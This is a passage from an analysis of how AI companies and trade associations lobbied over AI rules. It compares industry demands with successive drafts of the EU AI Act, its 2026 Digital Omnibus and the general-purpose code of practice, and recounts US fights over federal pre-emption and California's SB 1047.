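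A citation is only a rough measure of technical information, though. An engineer can spend ten pages explaining how her company tests its models without citing anything. Comparing comments of equal length also ignores one of the simplest ways to overwhelm an agency, which is to write more. In the formula, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by $2^{1.261}$, or about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would have about as many. Businesses also sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. The study is therefore strong evidence that businesses did not overwhelm regulators with citations, but weaker evidence that they did not do so with long or numerous comments.

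Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as researchers had found in public health. Just 38 organisations, or 5% of the commenters in this part of the analysis, made 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. An agency worried about commenters promoting their own research should look at individual organisations rather than at whether a comment came from a company.

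The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources. This goes too far, since the study did not record what position each comment took or how it used its sources. A campaign group can cite many kinds of sources that all support its own side. The researchers also suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, which is plausible, but the citation counts don't test it.

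Public comments are only one way to inform officials, and companies may have good reasons to leave out their best evidence, since competitors, journalists and lawyers can read what they submit. A company that can show an official its test results in a private meeting has little reason to publish them, while a university researcher who can't get a meeting has to put everything in the comment. Companies could therefore be officials' main source of technical information even though their comments cite very little. Tran and colleagues themselves point to industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

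Companies can also divide the work with their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. A company's own comment may contain little legal argument because its association has made that argument for it. One congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company could therefore support a rule in its own comment while its association opposed it.

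Comments on a proposed rule also don't cover the period before a draft exists. A European think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that this period may be the most important.

Together, the comments and interviews suggest that companies benefit more from officials knowing too little than from giving them too much to read. Information management, such as OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, came up in nine interviews. Frontier AI developers can withhold information, so Wagner's theory may suit industries such as chemicals better, where regulators already hold a lot of data.

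### What businesses said they wanted

Stigler's theory predicts that large companies will seek rules that keep competitors out. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of them dismissed the idea because AI developers had not yet commercialised their products, but that reason no longer makes sense given Anthropic's revenue. Another argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars, a reason that has held up better.

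The interviewees disagreed about why some companies ask for regulation. One thought some sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. Another said companies support rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular, and the former congressional staffer suspected large companies of wanting to turn their existing practices into law so that their rivals would have to match them. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. A chief executive's speech may therefore differ from what the company's lobbyists are asking for.

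Consultation replies are a more systematic record, because every organisation answers the same questions. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 replies from organisations in the EU to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act. Companies and business associations sent 201 of these replies. Respondents scored the importance of six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy, from 1 to 5. They also scored their concern about six risks, such as discrimination and threats to safety.

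| Type of organisation | Support for mandatory requirements | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Academic institutions | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.76 | 4.57 |

Businesses wanted lighter rules than everyone else did, but they still rated most of the requirements as important on this scale. Technology companies averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So in 2020, at least, technology companies were not the only businesses reluctant about strict AI rules.

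The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Businesses' predicted support for the requirements fell from about 4.4 in the country with the weakest sector to 4.1 in the one with the strongest, and their concern about AI fell from 4.1 to 3.8. Tallberg and colleagues expected this, because companies in a strong sector have more to gain from an innovation-friendly European market.

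If the pattern holds for frontier AI, a government that attracts AI companies will tend to hear from businesses that want lighter rules, even if none threatens to leave. But the study can't show that attracting the companies causes businesses to want lighter rules. A country's attitude to technology might produce both a strong AI sector and businesses with that preference, although the result held after adjusting for national wealth, population, corruption and democracy. The measure of sector strength covers start-ups, investment and listed companies, so a country with one large foreign research lab and few start-ups might score poorly.

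The scores are averages of general opinions, which don't commit respondents to supporting specific rules. A company can call human oversight very important and later oppose the clause that requires it. The consultation also closed more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people were thinking about how to regulate general-purpose models. Companies with good access to officials may not have replied, or may have saved their more controversial requests for a meeting.

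### From arguments to rules

Companies clearly try to shape how officials think about AI as well as what particular clauses require, and businesses on average want lighter rules than universities and charities do. The evidence on preferences is firmer than the ranking of channels, because Tallberg and colleagues asked hundreds of organisations identical questions, while the ranking rests on 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. The newspaper study by Birhane and colleagues does little to confirm that ranking. Its list of tactics draws partly on the same literature on capture that Wei and colleagues used, and it also cites their interviews, so the two teams would tend to find similar tactics.

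None of the five studies measures influence, $r - r_0$, and most have no adopted rule, $r$, to examine. The United States has no general AI law that the interviews and Senate hearings could help explain. Many of the 40 dockets led to guidance or reports instead of binding rules, which Tran and colleagues say left them without an outcome to test. The lack of an American law could be a result of lobbying, but Congress fails to pass most bills, and the interviews and transcripts don't show what it would have done if the companies had not been involved.

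A law did follow the European consultation, so a researcher could check whether the requirements that businesses scored lowest in 2020 came out weaker in the AI Act. Even if they did, $r_0$ would still be unknown, since the Commission might have had doubts about the same requirements before any company replied. A researcher would get better evidence by asking the officials who drafted a particular clause why they changed it, and checking their answers against the dated drafts.

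## Comparing company demands with the text of European AI law

The EU publishes drafts of its laws at several stages, and companies and trade associations publish many of their requests. A researcher can therefore compare a request with each version of a clause to see whether the clause moved closer to it. This gives much firmer evidence about the content of rules than lobbying budgets or lists of meetings do. It can't show $r_0$, the rule the EU would have adopted without the companies, and a careless comparison can make companies look far more successful than they were.

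### From a demand to a score

A small clause on registration shows how the comparison works. The AI Act lets a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market) decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field such as hiring, for example because it only does narrow clerical tasks. The 2024 version of the Act required a provider that made this decision to list the system in an EU database.

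The researcher starts by collecting companies' demands. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes two trade associations whose members include the largest technology companies. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems, while Dot Europe wanted to drop it only for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Both were responding to a call for evidence that closed about five weeks before the Commission published its proposal in November 2025. The dates matter because a request that arrives after a draft cannot have shaped it. Even an earlier request may only repeat what the association has heard officials are planning.

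The next step is to code each version of the law by breaking it into narrow questions, such as whom a duty covers, what it requires and when it starts, and recording the answers for every draft. Ideally, two people do this separately and compare results. For registration, one question is how many pieces of information a provider must enter. The 2024 Act required nine. The Commission proposed scrapping the duty, which is coded as zero. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty but cut the list to seven.

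The researcher can then measure movement towards the demand. If $x_0$ is the old rule, $x_1$ the new one and $d$ the demand,

$$\text{share of the demand met} = \frac{|x_0 - d| - |x_1 - d|}{|x_0 - d|}$$

Dot Europe wanted the rule cut from nine items to zero. The proposal did this, so it met 100% of the demand. The adopted law cut the rule only to seven items, meeting 2/9 of the demand, or 22%. This is a simple measure of preference attainment, and the result can depend heavily on whether the researcher stops at the proposal or also checks the adopted law.

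The 22% figure gives equal weight to all nine items, although some matter more than others. Lawmakers removed two items, a list of the countries where the provider sells the system and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The summary is probably what a journalist or campaigner would most want to read. Providers must still write down their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it.

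Finally, the researcher looks for distinctive wording that a demand and a draft share. An unusual term or a copied mistake is much better evidence of influence than a common legal phrase. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took a "disproportionate effort". The Commission's proposal contains the same phrase, but in a clause about removing sensitive data from AI training sets, and EU privacy law had already used it for years. For people's data requests, the Commission instead proposed to test whether the person was abusing the right. Software that searched for shared phrases would find this match, but it is very weak evidence that Google influenced the draft.

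Even a good match between a company's demands and the law's text can have other explanations. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of lobbying on EU privacy law, notes that the drafting tended to follow party lines. A member of the European Parliament who dislikes regulation may propose the same change as a company without reading the company's paper.

### Software for longer texts

Comparing drafts by hand is slow, so political scientists have borrowed tools from genetics and linguistics. The standard one, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into another. Adding or deleting a word counts as one edit, and replacing a word counts as two.

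The standard method of comparing texts works badly when drafters move a passage, because it counts every word as deleted and then written again. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) introduced a tool called DocuToads that counts a move as one edit. Moving a 100-word paragraph counts as 200 edits in the standard method but only one in DocuToads. The Digital Omnibus, for example, moved a provision on sensitive data from Article 10 of the AI Act to a new Article 4a and changed it somewhat.

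Hermansson and Cross tested both methods on twenty EU laws in which researchers had already counted 525 substantive amendments by hand. Across 60 pairs of drafts, the DocuToads distance explained 84% of the variation in the number of amendments, compared with 73% for the standard method. The tool is therefore a good way to find which articles changed most.

Counting edited words is a poor way to find out which changes mattered. Hermansson and Cross argue that the count is a credible guide to how much of substance changed, because every word counts in legislation, but the Digital Omnibus suggests otherwise. The old Act allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias only where "strictly necessary". The Commission's proposal dropped "strictly", and the adopted law restored it. Restoring the word adds 1 to the count. Changing "2 August 2026" to "2 December 2027" adds 4, although it postpones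 a large part of the Act by sixteen months. The ban on "nudifier" apps adds a few hundred. These numbers don't indicate whether a change made the law stricter or who wanted it.

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, compared texts by meaning rather than wording. They downloaded documents from lobby groups' websites, picked out 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups and had ChatGPT summarise each one in a few sentences. They also had it summarise about 51,000 speeches that members of the Parliament gave between 2014 and 2019. For 88,853 amendments, they gave it the old and new wording and asked what a lobbyist who wanted the change might write.

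Other software then scored how similar in meaning each group's texts were to each member's. Texts that take opposite positions can still score as similar. A speech in favour of a data-sharing agreement with the United States scored 0.904, where 1 is a perfect match, when compared with a paper opposing it. One version of the method therefore also used a model that detects contradictions to discard such pairs.

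The researchers had no list of actual links between members and lobby groups, so they checked their scores against retweets and published meetings. Given one pair that had met and one that had not, their best method scored the pair that had met higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiplying the number of a group's position papers by the number of a member's amendments was right 72% of the time, so analysing the texts added only a little to counting how active the groups and members were.

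False matches are a bigger problem than one would expect from the 78% figure. At Suresh and colleagues' chosen cut-off, the method found about a third of the retweet links and also flagged 5% of the pairs without one. If those rates held across all of the roughly 1.1 million possible pairs, of which only 8,754 had a retweet link, the method would flag about 2,800 pairs with a link and 55,000 without. Many of the 55,000 may still share an opinion, since people can agree without retweeting each other, but a flag alone does not establish a link.

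Suresh and colleagues warn that a link shows similar views, not influence, and they published no links for named members. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish their own position papers. Someone using the same method on the AI Act would therefore find DigitalEurope but miss OpenAI.

### General-purpose models in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's best-known demand was that lawmakers drop a proposed amendment to the AI Act. In April 2022, the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act had suggested treating AI that writes text as high-risk if readers could mistake the text for a human's. That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, and asked lawmakers to rely instead on a separate duty to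 tell people when they were dealing with AI or its output. The paper came to light through a request for documents, and Billy Perrigo reported on it in TIME in June 2023. The Parliament left the amendment out of its position, and the final Act has disclosure duties of this kind.

OpenAI got what it asked for on that clause, but the idea of disclosure did not come from OpenAI, because the Commission's original proposal already contained disclosure duties. OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, while the amendment was before the Parliament. OpenAI may have made the same case to members of the Parliament, or the members may have decided independently that treating all convincing AI-generated text as high-risk was unworkable. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments.

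The result looks different for the rules on general-purpose models as a whole.

| Version of the AI Act | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to these models |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk duties, which the Commission would adapt later, unless the developer ruled out high-risk uses |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Separate duties, including risk assessment and a summary of copyrighted training material |
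| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable |

Google and Microsoft wanted the Act to regulate businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. The law is further from what they wanted than the 2021 proposal was, but closer to the industry's position than the amendment that OpenAI disliked. A claim that companies "watered down" the Act therefore means little unless the person making it says which draft they are comparing the law with.

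The most likely reason for the stricter rules is that OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after sending its paper, and general-purpose AI became front-page news. In late 2023, however, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on model developers. Observers linked France's position to Mistral, and that spring OpenAI's Sam Altman had talked about leaving Europe. Comparing drafts shows that the duties survived this pressure, but it can't show what they would have been without it.

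### The code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties on general-purpose models only in broad terms, so companies had another chance to influence the details. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added these models late and left the rules underspecified. Formal technical standards would have taken too long to write, so the EU asked for a code of practice explaining how developers could comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way.

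Independent experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. By March, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list, although developers still had to consider risks to fundamental rights more generally. The compulsory list now covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

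This is a content change, and it benefits developers by giving them less to assess. It can also be explained without lobbying, since the Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and even quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants.

Companies did less well on outside testing. Google's Kent Walker criticised the draft code in February 2025, partly over third-party testing. The final version still calls for independent evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. For example, a developer can go without them if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. This should count as a partial success for Google.

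*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. It cites a June 2025 article in which Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that American firms were weakening the text. That April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had complained that access was unequal because model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to comment in large online meetings. This arrangement could be unfair even if it had no effect on the code, but it could also be sensible, since developers were the only companies that would have to follow the code.

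OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. A signature is hard to interpret, because a company might sign a code it had weakened or one it had never objected to.

The 2024 Act let the Commission approve a code by a legal act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus later removed that power, and the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council describe the power as not strictly necessary. The Commission can also no longer use it to put pressure on a company that refuses to sign.

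### Seven matches out of eight

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a package that also covered privacy law. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight of the proposed changes with industry demands. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, counted seven that closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The exception seems to be a change that would make it easier to let software take important decisions about people, which the analysis attributes mainly to insurers.

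Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both campaign against corporate influence, so they had a reason to look for matches. Their quotations are still useful because readers can check many of them against the linked original documents. Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. The other five concern data protection, although one would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

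The two groups started from changes in the proposal and then looked for companies that had wanted them, so seven out of eight is not the companies' success rate. A success rate has to start from the demands. Suppose an industry makes 40 requests and the Commission grants seven of them, along with one request from somebody else. Seven of the eight changes (88%) would match the industry's wishes, but the industry would have got only 7 of its 40 requests (18%). The analysis quotes two requests that the Commission did not grant in full: Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish all registration of AI systems.

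The analysis also concerns the proposal, and the three AI changes fared differently once the Parliament and the Council had dealt with them.

| What companies wanted | Commission proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| No registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Granted | Mostly refused: registration stays, with seven items instead of nine |
| High-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready | Partly granted: a shorter wait, with final deadlines | Partly granted: fixed dates, whether or not standards are ready |
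| Permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems | Granted, where "necessary" | Granted, where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards |

The request about sensitive data is the best match of the three. Google asked to extend Article 10(5) to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the adopted law covers other AI systems and models too. But the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, made almost the same request, so we can't tell from the text which of them persuaded the Commission, if either did. There is also a public-interest argument for the change, because a company may struggle to find racial bias in its software without data on race.

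The Good Lobby says that the Commission skipped public consultations and that the technology industry filled the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis The Good Lobby summarises, which takes several of its industry quotations from replies to a public call for evidence that charities could also have answered.

Meta had one recorded meeting with a far-right member in the previous Parliament and 38 in the current one by January 2026. Meta probably did pay these members more attention, but the figures exaggerate the increase because far-right parties won more seats in 2024 and, for most of the previous term, only members in certain key positions had to publish their meetings.

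### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Negotiators had hoped to finish in April, but a dispute over AI in products such as machines and medical devices delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it came into force three days later, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

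European companies and governments wanted a delay, as did large American companies. CCIA, a trade association that represents several of the American companies, asked for at least twelve months after the relevant standards, guidance and codes became available. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at the time. France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk duties the day before the Commission proposed one.

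The table covers the main changes to the AI Act. The column on who asked lists those who publicly supported each change. Their support didn't necessarily cause it.

| Subject | Old duty and date | New duty and date | Who asked | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Risk management, documentation and human oversight from 2 August 2026 | The same duties from 2 December 2027 | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta; Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies; France and Germany | Timing, but some systems may escape for good |
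| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028; the Commission can limit duties that product law already covers | Many of the same companies and governments | Both |
| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act duties from 2 August 2027 | Similar duties under machinery law by 2 August 2028 | European machinery makers; Germany | Both |
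| "Nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | No specific ban in the AI Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Members of the Parliament and national governments, after an outcry over images made with the chatbot Grok | Content (stricter) |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; no delay for new ones | CCIA, as part of its general request for delay | Timing |
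| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Register nine items from 2 August 2026 | Register seven items, in practice from 2 December 2027 | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, which wanted no registration | Both |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Only providers of high-risk systems could use it, from 2 August 2026 | Other providers and users of AI can too, from 27 July 2026 | Google; Information Technology Industry Council | Both |
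| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers had to ensure a sufficient level from 2 February 2025 | Employers must support training but need not guarantee a level, from 27 July 2026 | Businesses, particularly on behalf of small firms | Content |
| Help for smaller companies | Simpler paperwork and lower fines for small and medium-sized firms | Much of the same help for somewhat larger firms, from 27 July 2026 | The Commission, citing the needs of growing European firms | Content |
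| Supervision of chatbots and other systems built on a company's own model | Shared between national authorities and the EU's AI Office | Mostly the AI Office alone, from 27 July 2026 | The Commission | Content (enforcement) |

Frontier AI developers got less from the Omnibus than the campaign groups implied in their headline. Their duties as makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The European companies that asked for a two-year pause got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. Developers also became subject to the new ban, which covers general image generators as well as apps designed to undress people in images. The provider of a general image generator breaks the law if it has not put reasonable safeguards in place and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the generator.

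European manufacturers were probably the clearest winners. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act and an aviation law. The adopted version also amends the machinery law, a change made during negotiations that an analysis of the proposal could not have covered. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient no longer counts as one, provided its failure would not endanger anyone.

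A working document that the European Parliament and Council used in May helps trace changes like these. It puts the Commission's proposal, the two institutions' positions and the draft agreement in four columns. In one introductory paragraph, for example, the Commission proposed "effective application" of the rules, the Council "effective and simple" application, and the Parliament "effective, simple and uniform" application. The draft agreement used the Parliament's words. A researcher can therefore see which institution introduced a change and look for lobbying there, instead of assuming that every change began at the Commission.

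### When a delay is more than a delay

The new date for hiring software leaves the duties the same but changes which systems they cover. Another article of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider significantly changes their design. Moving the start date therefore also moves the cut-off for this exemption. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool to private employers on one of the following dates and never redesigns it.

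| First sold | Under the old dates | Under the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| October 2026 | Must comply | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply |

The delay permanently exempts the tool first sold in October 2026 from the duties. The company can keep selling new copies after December 2027 because the European Parliament and Council clarified that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

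How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products, because a significant design change would end the exemption. A simple program that scores job applications might stay the same for a decade, while a product built on a frontier model may change every few months. The delay is therefore most likely to become permanent for older kinds of software, which frontier developers mostly don't sell.

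The delay also saves companies money. Suppose a company would spend €1 million on preparing for the rules and €300,000 a year on following them. A sixteen-month delay saves it €400,000 in running costs. It still has to spend the €1 million, but doing so sixteen months later is worth about €63,000 at 5% interest. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent their preparation money and now compete with rivals that waited. If they expect another delay, they may wait next time too.

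The delayed duties begin in December 2027, too late to help someone whom an unfair hiring tool rejects earlier that year. Privacy and discrimination laws still apply, and the AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the problem when they say that the delay leaves companies free to release risky systems "without any safeguards". But discrimination is often difficult to prove without the records that the Act would make companies keep.

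A delay can also lead to changes in content. Meta asked for a pause to give the EU time to make "meaningful reforms". The adopted law requires the Commission to specify during the delay, by August 2027, where product laws already protect people well enough for it to limit parts of the AI Act. The Commission cannot reduce the overall level of protection, but companies will have many chances to argue about what that means.

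The EU's failed ePrivacy Regulation, which would have tightened the rules on online tracking, is a precedent. According to a court document that the two campaign groups quote, Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the law. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, eight years after making it. Google's statement doesn't prove that it caused the delay, since national governments also disagreed for years, but the case shows that a delayed proposal may never become law.

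It is possible to separate the two kinds of change on paper. Suppose a duty protects the public by 8 points a month. Lawmakers delay it by 16 months and also weaken it to 7 points. After the weaker duty has been in force for $m$ months, the total loss is

$$\text{protection lost} = \underbrace{8 \times 16}_{\text{timing}} + \underbrace{(8 - 7) \times m}_{\text{content}}$$

The delay does 128 points of damage. The weaker wording does 1 point a month, so it takes 128 months, or almost eleven years, to do as much. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years should worry more about the delay, while someone who expects the law to last for decades should worry more about the wording. The points are invented, but any attempt to add timing and content together requires choosing how far ahead to look.

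### Why the EU postponed the duties

The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards it had requested in 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still not ready. These standards tell a company in detail how to meet a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough. The European Parliament and Council add that some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. They conclude that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

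This explanation fits the pattern of changes fairly well. The long delays apply to high-risk duties, which depend on standards. The existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models depend much less on standards, and they kept their dates. If lawmakers had done what Meta wanted, they would have paused those too. National governments also had reasons to want more time, and gave themselves an extra year to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision.

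But the industry groups CCIA and DigitalEurope also based their requests on missing standards and guidance, so the Commission's reason can't show whether it reached the decision by itself. The standards bodies also rely on experts from companies. Those companies could have helped create the reason for the delay by slowing the work down, though nothing in the texts suggests that they did. The Commission already knew that the standards were late when it refused a pause in July 2025, so something else probably helped change its mind by November. That could have been pressure from companies, from France and Germany, or from the Trump administration.

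Critics disagree about how much the reform changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". The campaign groups call it a major deregulation. Raposo is closer to the truth about stand-alone high-risk systems, because the wording of the duties on them hardly changed. She is less convincing about machinery and about products that reach the market during the delay, which may never have to comply.

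The Parliament and the Council also rejected the part of the Commission's plan that tied the start date to the standards. The Commission had wanted the duties on stand-alone systems to begin six months after it confirmed that the necessary support was ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The adopted law keeps only the December 2027 date. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but they will get the twelve months they asked for only if all the standards are available by 2 December 2026. If important standards are still missing next autumn, companies will be able to ask for another postponement on the same grounds.

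## The American fight over federal and state AI rules

The United States has no general federal AI law, so much of the dispute is about whether states may write their own. Federal pre-emption of state laws can make regulation lighter or stricter, depending on what Congress puts in their place. Suppose California and New York regulate frontier developers at 4 on the strictness scale from 0 to 10, and the other 48 states don't regulate them at all. If Congress only blocks state laws, the two states fall to 0. If it also sets a national standard of 5, the rules become stricter in all 50 states. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that supports pre-emption wants lighter or stricter rules until it says what should replace the state laws.

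### A ten-year ban that failed

OpenAI asked for federal pre-emption of state AI laws in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its plans for AI. It wanted relief from those laws for developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google and Meta also asked the federal government to override state laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard to replace them. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban.

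Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and called for a federal transparency rule instead.

On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The idea had more support than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate version, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the copying of artists' voices. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and once the ban was sure to fail, Cruz himself voted to remove it.

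The largest companies clearly lost, but Anthropic wasn't necessarily the reason. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general had also objected. They had their own powers to protect and would probably have opposed the ban even if Anthropic had said nothing. Tennessee also has a large music industry, an older interest of the kind Ball expects to seek restrictions on AI.

### More duties in each new proposal

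Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn to include it in the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders left it out. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order helped the companies, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law, so it did not give them the legal certainty they had wanted from Congress.

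The White House then proposed a framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules so that Congress could set a national standard. Congress had made little progress by June 2026, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state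 laws* (2026).

In July the same two members and four others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

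| Date | Proposal | Duties on frontier developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | None | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state laws | None | In force, but cannot cancel state laws |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Audits twice a year | House Democrats rejected the draft |
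| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with uniform national standards | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate draft that overrides state AI laws | A duty of care; the government could block unsafe models | Not passed |

Companies that want pre-emption now have to concede more to get it. In 2025 they asked for it in return for voluntary cooperation, but by September 2026 senators were discussing it in return for a federal power to block their products. This is evidence against the idea that companies control the federal agenda. However, they have so far avoided any binding federal duties, so a developer that mainly wanted to keep Congress from regulating it has largely got what it wanted.

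Congress passes few bills of any kind, which is part of the explanation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower pre-emption, but Trump would still have to sign it.

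### How California's law lost its strictest duties

State laws have changed far more than the federal one, and their successive drafts show which duties were removed. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than \$100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

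Anthropic sent Wiener a list of requested changes in July. He adopted several of them in August and publicly credited the company's suggestions. He removed the bill's new state agency for frontier models, as Anthropic wanted. The bill had also let the state's attorney general sue a developer before any harm occurred, while Anthropic wanted penalties only after actual harm. Wiener kept these early lawsuits but limited them to imminent threats.

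This is unusually good evidence of influence because the requests were specific and came before the amendments, and the legislator who made the changes acknowledged the company's part. We still can't tell what rule California would have had without the requests, because investors and other developers disliked the same clauses and Wiener needed votes. Here, even the developer best known for wanting regulation used its influence to soften a bill.

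Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the subject. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

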